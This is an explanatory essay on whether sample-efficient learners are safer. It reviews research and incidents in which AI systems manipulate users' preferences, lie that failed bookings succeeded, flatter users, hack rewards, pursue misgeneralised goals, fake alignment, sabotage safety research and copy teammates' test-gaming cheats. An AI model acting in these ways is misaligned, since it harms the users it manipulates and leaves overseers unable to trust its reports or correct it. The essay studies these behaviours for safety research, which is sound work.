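An ordinary A/B test misses most of the benefit of exploration, because a video that one group of users discovers becomes available to the other group too. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, therefore divided the videos as well as the users. On a large short-video platform, one group of users had places reserved for new and little-watched videos, and the other didn't. The researchers then counted the videos that succeeded after this help had ended.

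| Positive interactions after the help ended | Period | Change in number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +59% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +54% |

The gap between the groups kept widening, partly because creators whose work got a chance made more videos that succeeded. Su and colleagues argue that a larger choice of videos eventually benefits users enough to outweigh the short-term loss.

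These losses are tiny compared with the harm exploration can do in medicine, so better sample efficiency could spare users only a little inconvenience. However, the experiments measured lost engagement, not distress or other harm, and an average over millions of people could hide a few who had a very bad experience.

### Gaining reward by changing the user

A recommender can raise its reward by learning what people like, or by making them like things that are easier to supply. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when a learner will change users' preferences rather than learn them. It uses *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs, such as when a news site's angry headlines drive moderate readers away and leave an audience that is easier to predict.

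A *myopic* learner, which counts only the immediate reward, shouldn't give up reward now to make such changes, because the benefit comes later. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which cooperating loses half a point now and gains one point at the next step. A myopic learner should therefore never cooperate, and standard myopic learners almost never did.

The result changed when the researchers added an outer loop that regularly replaced the worst fifth of a population of learners with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate had better recent scores, so the outer loop copied them, and cooperation spread even though each learner was still myopic. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and shorter intervals between replacements. Q-learning, a common algorithm, kept cooperating in three of five runs without an outer loop, even when set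 to ignore future reward, because its current action was correlated with its previous one.

The researchers then simulated a news recommender in which showing an article increases a person's interest in similar ones and affects how likely that type of person is to return. With the outer loop, the system learned to predict clicks in fewer steps, but it also changed people's interests sooner and to a greater extent. When learners were compared at the same accuracy, the outer loop was associated with less change in users below 60 per cent accuracy and more change above it. A weak learner may be unable to exploit its influence on users.

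Companies run their own outer loop when they test many versions of a recommender and keep the ones with the best results. *AutoLR* (2026) describes AI agents that speed up part of this work by proposing changes to a recommender and using past results to decide which to try. The agents completed 1,586 evaluations across two feeds, though people still controlled the A/B tests and the final rollout. If companies select for engagement, they could keep versions that change users, even if nobody designed those versions to do so.

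### Simulated users who become easier to please

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a learner that plans ahead. It makes 30 recommendations to a simulated reader, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing article each time, and earns reward for clicks. After seeing articles from the opposing side, a partisan reader is more likely to click on articles from their own side.

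With left-wing readers, the learned policy had three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it identified what the reader liked. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, which the reader rarely clicked but which made them more partisan. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. It didn't use this strategy with centrists, because it couldn't polarise them.

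Manipulating a reader's preferences can increase total clicks over a session. One of the simulated readers starts by clicking on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of right-wing ones, so 30 left-wing articles would get 12 clicks. Suppose that showing ten right-wing articles first is enough to raise the reader's left-wing click rate to 75 per cent, the maximum in the simulation. Those ten articles get one click and the 20 left-wing articles that follow get 15, for a total of 16. The manipulation increases total clicks only if the session lasts at least 19 recommendations, so a learner that plans less far ahead would have no incentive to use it.

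Repeated training runs kept producing the manipulative policy, even though a simple policy earned similar reward by recommending at random for ten steps and then recommending only the most successful source. The manipulative policy also worked on types of reader absent from its training, because it had learned from other readers how to identify and polarise a new one.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, found a similar effect with simulated users whose tastes drift towards whatever they expect to see. Users with some tastes choose more predictably, which makes them easier to engage. A policy that planned ahead scored 7.49 for engagement, compared with 5.71 for a myopic one. But when the researchers judged the chosen items by users' initial tastes, the policy that planned ahead scored −0.08 and the myopic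 one scored 1.99. The myopic policy also shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but by less.

All three studies used simulated users that were designed to change in response to recommendations. The results show that learning algorithms can find and exploit such an effect if it exists, but not how large it is in real people.

Many current systems may also have little incentive to exploit it. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) say in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* that deployed systems such as OneRec learn to match an existing ranking model rather than optimise long-term reward. Their own music recommender simulates a listener's future responses and picks the track with the highest predicted long-term return. They tested it only on historical data, but the incentive will become stronger if such methods reach real users.

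### Learning speed under a good and a bad reward

A system that learns a person's needs in fewer interactions can help sooner, but if its reward is wrong, it can also learn the person's weaknesses sooner. In a hypothetical example, someone receives 1,000 recommendations, each worth 0.5 points to them until the system has learned what they respond to. A slow learner takes 500 recommendations to do this, and a fast one takes 50. After that, each recommendation is worth 0.8 points if the reward matches the person's interests, but −0.2 points if the reward is clicks and the person can't resist gambling videos.

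| | Slow learner | Fast learner |
|---|---|---|
| Good reward | 650 | 785 |
| Bad reward | 150 | −165 |

Faster learning adds 135 points per person under the good reward and subtracts 315 under the bad one. The same reward can be good for most people and bad for a few. If clicks are a bad reward for only 2 people in 100, switching to the fast learner gains 13,230 points for the other 98 and loses 630 for those two. The average rises by 126 points per person, so an A/B test would favour the switch, even though it leaves two people worse off than if they had never used the service.

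Slow learning delays the harm and may give somebody time to notice it. If a safety team fixes the reward after 300 recommendations, the fast learner has made 250 harmful recommendations to the gambler and the slow learner has made none. If nobody notices for 10,000 recommendations, the totals are 9,950 and 9,500, so the difference in learning speed hardly matters.

### Chatbots that learn from a thumbs-up

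Chatbots raise the same problem when they learn from users' approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a safety-trained language model and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, some users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit, such as drug use, and rewarded the model for giving it. In another, a booking tool failed, and users gave bad ratings when the model admitted this.

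Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage the harmful habits and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. When only 2 per cent of the simulated users in the first setting rewarded harmful encouragement, it learned to recognise them from their background information and gave everyone else normal advice. This happened even when the background information didn't describe them as gullible.

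This model had learned from other users how to recognize vulnerable people, so it could treat a new vulnerable user badly from its first reply. Limiting how fast a system learns about each individual would therefore offer little protection if the system has already learned from a large population.

The model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely changed. Adding ordinary safety examples improved some test scores but reduced the harm only slightly, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the trained model from lying, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

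In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought these changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

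The update had passed OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific pre-release test for flattery and released the update. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

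More data would probably not have prevented this. A larger A/B test would have measured more precisely how much people liked the new version, but the problem was that they liked some replies that were bad for them. Quick monitoring and a working rollback limited the damage. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

Neither case isolates the effect of learning speed. Williams and colleagues used simulated users, and OpenAI changed several things at once. But both cases show that user approval can be a misspecified reward, and a more efficient learner would follow it too.

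### Slower updates, surveys and penalties

One response is to update systems less often. In the simple game from Krueger and colleagues, learners invested in changing their future inputs less often when the intervals between replacements were longer. Slower updates also give people time to check each version. But a recommender that updates slowly handles new videos and changing interests badly, and it will still eventually reach a harmful policy if the reward favours one.

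Krueger and colleagues also tried moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none stayed long enough to benefit from the changes it had caused. This largely solved the problem in the simple tests, but it didn't work well in the news simulation.

Another option is to reward satisfaction instead of clicks. Su and colleagues used a model that predicts answers to a satisfaction survey to count the daily users who had satisfying interactions. A survey can detect some regret that watch time misses, particularly if people are surveyed days later. But someone whose tastes have changed may sincerely report being satisfied, and a system that learns from survey answers has an incentive to influence them, as it does with a thumbs-up.

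Carroll and colleagues penalised unwanted changes in taste directly. They compared each user's tastes with those the user started with and those the user would have developed under random recommendations. Adding both comparisons to the reward cut the long-term policy's engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, but raised its score when judged by users' original tastes from −0.08 to 6.21.

The method needs a model of how people's tastes change, which the researchers fitted to past behaviour. That model correctly ranked the penalised policy above the unpenalised one, but it overestimated the combined score of a policy trained inside it without a penalty, predicting 7.17 when the true score was 3.36. The designers must also decide which changes are acceptable. Someone who develops an interest in politics by reading good articles has changed too, and a strict penalty would discourage the system from recommending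 those articles.

### Evidence from real users

Experiments with real people support part of the mechanism. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their simulated polarisation on studies in which heavy exposure to opposing political views on social media often strengthened people's existing views. Those studies changed what people saw but didn't show a recommender learning to polarise anyone for reward. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how often recommenders manipulate preferences in practice.

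Tests of live recommenders don't establish whether ranking by engagement harms people. In the Brazilian test, *Multi-Decoder OneRec* reports a 0.19 per cent rise in the number of people who came back after seven days. They could have returned because they valued the service or because they found it hard to stop using. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to track people's sleep, mood or later regrets and compare them with those of a group given a different ranking.

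They would also have to check for harm to small groups of users, which is hard to detect in an average. If a change harms only 2 per cent of users, its effect on the average is one fiftieth of its effect on those users, and detecting it takes about 2,500 times as many people. A study that could detect the harm with 1,000 vulnerable people would need 2.5 million ordinary users if nobody could tell in advance who was vulnerable. Large platforms have enough users for such a test, but they would need to measure something other than clicks and watch time.

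## Do faster learners also spread unwanted behaviour further?

The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained used what it had learned from earlier users to manipulate new ones. *Generalisation* means applying what a learner picked up in some situations to others. It also saves samples, since a learner that carries a lesson over to a hundred situations doesn't have to learn it a hundred times. This suggests an argument that fast learners are more dangerous:

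1. Some learners need few samples because they generalise strongly.
2. Strong generalisation carries over mistaken goals and bad habits as well as useful skills.
3. Such learners therefore show unwanted behaviour after less experience, and in more situations, than slow learners do.

If the argument is right, efficient learners lose some of their safety advantage. The claim that a learner does less harm if it needs half as many interactions depends on both learners finishing with the same policy, but a learner that carries a bad habit into more situations finishes with a worse policy. Suppose a factory robot does 50 tasks, and practice on one of them teaches it to press too hard. Engineers have one process to fix if the habit stays in that task, but if it carries over to 30 tasks, they may find it in the one they are testing and miss it in the other 29.

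### Which efficient learners generalise strongly?

Reusing stored data can save many samples without spreading an unwanted behaviour very far. Everett and colleagues extended each recorded peg-insertion step to 729 positions. A habit of pressing too hard would have spread to all of those positions, but it wouldn't have changed how the arm opens a drawer. Making more network updates for each recorded step also saves samples without linking one task to another.

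Large pretrained models link tasks much more closely. A language model uses many of the same weights to write code, answer medical questions and book restaurants, so training that rewards cheating in code can also change its medical answers. Sharing weights also helps the model learn a new task from a few examples.

Engineers can train a robot without changing all of its pretrained model. In RL Token, the large model stays frozen and practice changes only a small network for one task. The robot still learns quickly, but any bad habit it picks up stays in the small network. Flaws already in the frozen model can affect every task that uses it. How far a new habit can spread therefore depends on which weights training changes, so it can differ greatly between two learners with the same sample efficiency.

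### Wrong rewards and wrong goals

Before the recent work on language models, researchers had shown that a capable learner can go wrong by exploiting a flawed reward or by learning the wrong goal from a correct one.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied *reward hacking*, in which a learner scores well by exploiting a flaw in the reward. It tested nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, a COVID-19 response, blood glucose control and an Atari game. In one traffic task, cars had to merge onto a highway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks let the car they controlled merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car before it could merge, which kept the more numerous cars on the highway moving fast. Average speed rose, but so did average journey time, because the people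 in the stopped car were stuck.

For five of the nine flawed rewards, stronger learners did worse by the designers' true standard, and in four of those cases performance dropped suddenly at a certain network size. There was no such decline with the other four rewards. For example, when the Atari agent was rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew better and scored more points in the ordinary game.

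"Stronger" mostly meant a larger network, though Pan and colleagues also varied the precision of the controls, the quality of the sensors and the length of training. Length of training is the closest of these to sample efficiency. In an Atari task whose reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell as training continued. A more efficient learner might go through the same stages in fewer steps. If a slow learner's true reward peaked after 40 million steps and a fast learner's after 4 million, engineers who stopped both at 10 million would stop the slow learner while it was still improving and the fast one well past its peak. If they stopped each learner at the same level of flawed reward instead, the two policies would be about equally good.

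In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave their learners a correct reward. In the platform game CoinRun, the learner earned ten points for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the learner still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a policy stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

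The learner can also come to pursue something for its own sake that was only a means to its goal. In one game, it earned reward for opening chests with keys. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was worth collecting. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the learner still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the spare keys were worthless.

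A learner can competently pursue the wrong goal in a new setting only if its training was varied enough to teach robust skills and some substitute goal earned a similar reward in training. Langosco and colleagues expect learners to pick up substitutes that are easier to learn than the intended goal. In a game where the coin is always at the right-hand end of the training levels, "run right" is simpler than "find the coin", so a learner may reach a high score quickly partly because it has learned the wrong goal.

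It is hard to predict which substitute a learner will choose. One learner, trained to reach a yellow line in a maze, later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It followed colour over shape, going to the gem 89 per cent of the time, not counting mazes where the line blocked the way. But in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained learners to find coloured shapes in similar mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

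### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Language models provide the clearest evidence that unwanted behaviour can spread far beyond the training task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained several models to write code with security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then also gave toxic and harmful responses to general questions, with the strongest effects in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, didn't have this effect. The models had apparently learned something about harming the user as well as about code. This was supervised training, in which a model imitates example answers, so it involved no reward or exploration.

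In November 2025, Anthropic found a similar spread in reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a pretrained model ways to cheat on coding tasks, using either invented documents or instructions, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production systems. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to the coding tasks. It pretended to share its developers' aims in 50 per cent of responses on one test and sabotaged safety research in 12 per cent of cases on another. Golechha, Black and Bloom ran a version of the experiment with published code and report some of the same misbehaviour in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

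MacDiarmid and colleagues found that when the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model cheated as often as before, but less of the misbehaviour carried over to other situations. A model can therefore learn the same trick equally well but generalise it to very different degrees, depending on whether the trick seems acceptable. This weakens the argument that fast learning itself causes the spread.

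Unwanted behaviour can spread within a few training steps and still take a lot of data to do so. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes an experiment in which training on invented documents changed how often a model cheated. Most of the change came in the first 64 training steps, but those steps covered about 59 million tokens (words or parts of words), or several hundred novels' worth of text.

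### Serving the grader

In reinforcement learning, a *grader* is the program that scores a model's answers. A model may learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, even when its users or developers want something else. This is difficult to detect, because a good grader rewards what people want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two motives as follows:

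1. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each version.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. For the other copy, the documents reversed these preferences.
3. They gave both copies coding tasks that forced a choice between finishing the task and keeping an explicit promise.
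4. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise.

For an early version of the model, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing broke its promise 40 per cent of the time, and the other copy 24 per cent. For a version from late in the run, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 sets of coding tests, the models also became more inclined, on average, to adopt the coding style they believed the grader preferred.

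The two versions differed in how much reinforcement learning they had received, not in how efficiently they had learned from it. The later version was probably also more capable, so the comparison can't separate the effect of capability from that of training. Højmark and colleagues also found a strong effect from training in reward hacking. A version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that had received this training shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

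### How training strengthens a trait that nobody rewards

Training can make a trait more common even if the reward never mentions it, as long as the trait tends to appear in answers that score well. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that biologists use for natural selection. For a trait that one can recognise in an answer, such as flattery, each update changes its average level by

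$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

where $s$ is how much of the trait an answer contains and $\omega$ is the factor by which the update multiplies that answer's probability. The covariance is positive if the update favours answers with the trait. For example, suppose that 20 per cent of a model's answers are flattering and an update makes each of them 1.5 times as likely. Flattering answers then make up 30 per cent of the total, and the covariance is 0.1.

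Soubki and colleagues tested this by training a small language model on arithmetic questions with four answer options. Each question included someone's suggested answer, and the model earned reward only for the correct answer, whether or not it matched the suggestion. When at least half the suggestions in training were correct, compared with the quarter expected from random guessing, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The training used only 1,600 questions, with eight attempts at each.

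We can use the same equation to see what faster learning would change. The average reward rises by $\operatorname{Cov}(\omega, r)$, where $r$ is the reward for an answer, so the amount of the trait gained per point of reward is

$$\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta R} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s)}{\operatorname{Cov}(\omega, r)}$$

If every change in probability is twice as large, both covariances double and their ratio stays the same. A learner that is efficient only because it makes larger updates would therefore pick up the trait from fewer samples, but would have about as much of the trait when it reached a given score.

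*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model in which reasoning about what the grader wants competes with ordinary skill at each task. Each approach becomes more common when it earns more reward, and it improves with use. Reasoning about the grader can win because it works better from the start or because it improves faster. If a learner were more efficient because larger updates made everything improve ten times as fast, the same approach would win ten times sooner. But if it were more efficient because lessons carried over more strongly from one task to another, a different approach could win, because reasoning about the grader can benefit from practice on every task.

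The toy model also predicts that more varied training will favour reasoning about the grader. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) develops a more formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several training set-ups. Such measurements would let researchers test arguments that are so far mostly qualitative.

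If the toy model's prediction is right, it complicates the usual remedy for goal misgeneralisation, which is to vary the training tasks. If the coin is sometimes in the middle of the level, "run right" stops working and the learner has to look for the coin. But "do what the grader rewards" works in training however varied the tasks are, because the grader is present in every one.

### Cheating after one example

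A language model can also change its behaviour without any training, from something it reads during a task, and this can take very few examples. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty and only code that broke the rules could pass it. Each agent could read a record of its teammates' submissions, which marked code that passed the tests as accepted.

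| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One example was enough to change the behaviour of all three models considerably. But Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid thinks lack of skill is unlikely to explain why the model didn't copy the cheat, since it recognised the problem every time. A capable model can evidently read an example of cheating without copying it.

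The agents may also have treated the example as permission rather than as a lesson in how to cheat. In teams with an empty record, 4 of 68 agents cheated when they were not told how the system accepts work. Among single agents told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing any example.

The cheating spread further between agents than between problems. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work, one planted cheater could start the spread. When nobody posted warnings, 30 per cent of agents were cheating by the end of the first problem. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents that Vaid counted cheated. In a separate test within one conversation, after seeing a cheat accepted, 70 per cent of agents cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had started with an empty record.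 When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39 per cent. Since the models' weights never changed, most of the effect disappeared when the conversation ended.

### What the experiments varied

To test whether sample efficiency makes unwanted behaviour spread, researchers would have to vary it. The main studies varied other things.

| Source | What varied | Type of learning |
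|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Network size, training steps, controls, sensors | Reinforcement learning |
| Langosco and colleagues | Variety of the training levels | Reinforcement learning |
| Betley and colleagues | Content and framing of the examples | Supervised |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | How the instructions presented cheating | Reinforcement learning |
| Højmark and colleagues | Amount of reinforcement learning, beliefs about the grader | Reinforcement learning, then documents |
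| Soubki and colleagues | How often suggestions were right | Reinforcement learning |
| Vaid | Teammates' work that the agent could see | Reading during the task |

Vaid comes closest to measuring sample efficiency, by counting how many examples it takes to change an agent's behaviour. But it does this only for cheating, so it can't show whether models that learn useful skills from few examples are also quicker to cheat. The other studies provide only indirect evidence, by showing that unwanted behaviour can spread or that it increases with capability or training.

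No published experiment appears to take learners that reach the same final ability from different numbers of samples and compare how far their unwanted behaviour spreads. The closest is Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, where copying the most successful learners sped up learning but also gave the system an incentive to change users' interests. The incentive alone may explain why those interests changed more, rather than the faster learning.

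CoinRun would suit a direct test because it belongs to a set of games designed for studying sample efficiency and generalisation. Researchers could train several learners with the coin always at the end of the level, and record how many steps each needed to complete 90 per cent of levels. They would then move the coin and count how often each learner ran past it. Some pairs of learners should differ only in how many updates they make per stored step, and others only in whether they start from a pretrained vision system. If the danger comes from strong generalisation, pretraining should change how often learners run past the coin more than extra updates do.

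### Corrections can spread too

A learner that picks up bad habits from a few examples may also learn corrections from a few. In the factory example, the habit of pressing too hard has spread to 30 tasks. If a correction on one carries over to 80 per cent of the other 29, about six flawed tasks remain. A learner that generalised less would have had fewer flawed tasks, but engineers would have to fix each one separately.

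In CoinRun, a small share of corrective examples made the learner much more likely to pursue the coin. These examples were levels with the coin placed at random, and they made up just 2 per cent of the training levels, which would be 200 in a training set of 10,000.

Training can also give rare cases more weight. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one level out of 10,000. A learner that always runs right loses at most 0.01 per cent of its average reward, so ordinary training barely discourages it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that minimises the worst expected regret instead of maximising average reward. Missing the coin in that one level then counts in full. The paper proves that a learner can keep a wrong goal while coming close to the best average reward, but not while coming close to the lowest worst-case regret. In simple grid worlds,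 methods that choose training levels by regret resisted goal misgeneralisation better than training on random levels did, though they didn't always find the ideal policy.

There is evidence that good behaviour also spreads in language models. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) supplemented a standard reinforcement learning mixture with a small amount of training in traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 tests of behaviour, including tests for deception and reward hacking, than a model trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. In a further experiment, good behaviour trained only in health conversations carried over to other subjects.

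The model was also harder to push towards harmful answers with hostile instructions, but it still responded normally to instructions asking for helpful ones. If this result generalises, early training in good behaviour could protect a model against bad habits it would otherwise pick up later. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the core results with the open model GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results with other models. They think their training data may not have been good enough to improve the newer models, which also had less room for improvement.

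Corrections don't always remove what a learner acquired earlier. Brown and Young trained maze learners for three million steps to reach one object, then for another three million to reach a different one. The learners kept some preference for features of the first object even when the second object had none of them. When the two objects shared a feature, such as the colour red, the preference for it grew stronger and hindered learning about the new shape. So a learner that acquires a wrong goal early may keep it even after learning the right behaviour.

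Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that tries to satisfy its grader can respond to corrective training by updating its beliefs about what graders reward, without changing its preferences. It would then behave well wherever it expected that grader and might behave badly elsewhere. Fast learning wouldn't solve this, because the model would quickly learn to pass the tests.

Timing also affects how well a correction works. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheating teammate led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and two warnings to 2. But when the record already labelled the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated after a warning, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label.

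### Would a slow learner get there anyway?

If the reward is wrong, a slow learner may reach the same bad policy after more samples. In the Atari task with too little weight on smooth movement, longer training alone lowered the true reward. The ratio derived from Soubki and colleagues' work implies that a slow learner would also pick up just as much of an unrewarded trait as a fast one by the time it reached the same score. Slower learning does give people more time to notice a problem.

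A more reliable response is to limit how far a learner pursues a reward that might be wrong. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several works on this idea. Engineers can stop training when the true reward starts to fall, if they can measure it. They can also penalise a policy for moving away from trusted behaviour, as RL Token does by keeping its small network close to the frozen model's proposals. A fast learner reaches these limits sooner than a slow one but goes no further.

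A slow learner may still be safer if training is short. For example, a slow learner might need a million steps to discover a way to exploit the reward, and a fast one 100,000. If a company can run only 200,000 steps on real hardware, only the fast learner will find the exploit, but both will find it in 20 million steps of simulation.

### Should efficiency research count as safety research?

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue that safety research should improve safety relative to general capability. They are concerned about *capability externalities*, side effects of safety work that make AI systems generally more capable. In their checklist, they ask researchers whether a project advances general goals such as efficiency, optimisation and sequential decision-making. By this standard, most research on sample efficiency is capability research. A method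 that halves the data a robot needs to learn to insert a plug will probably also help it learn tasks that nobody has checked for safety.

Companies that want robots to learn a task in an afternoon already have a commercial reason to fund research on sample efficiency, so money set aside for safety would add less there than in areas with no such demand. This applies even if making fewer attempts, at the same rate of harm per attempt, reduces harm whether or not we call the research safety work.

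In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) combined language models' results on standard ability tests into one capability score per model and checked how closely scores on various safety benchmarks correlated with it. Many correlated strongly, so a more capable model would look safer on those benchmarks even without any safety work.

A benchmark for reinforcement learning could have the same weakness. Suppose it counts accidents until the learner reaches 90 per cent success, and the learner has one accident per 1,000 steps. Cutting training from 100,000 steps to 10,000 lowers the count from 100 to 10, even though each step is as dangerous as before. To show progress beyond efficiency, the benchmark would also have to report accidents per step and test how learners with the same score behave in new situations. Jagadeesh and colleagues partly address this problem by comparing two models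 with the same starting point and amount of computation, so extra training can't explain the better behaviour.

Some kinds of efficiency are more specific to safety. Saunders and colleagues needed 120 attempted catastrophes to train a program that blocks them in Pong. A method that needed only 12 would require much less human time for oversight, even if the learner took just as long to master the game. The same applies to learning a safety limit from fewer violations, or to making one correction carry over to more tasks. These methods could also improve capabilities, since an algorithm that learns prohibitions from a few examples may learn skills that way too. Researchers can check for this by testing whether the method also speeds up learning on a task with no safety limit.
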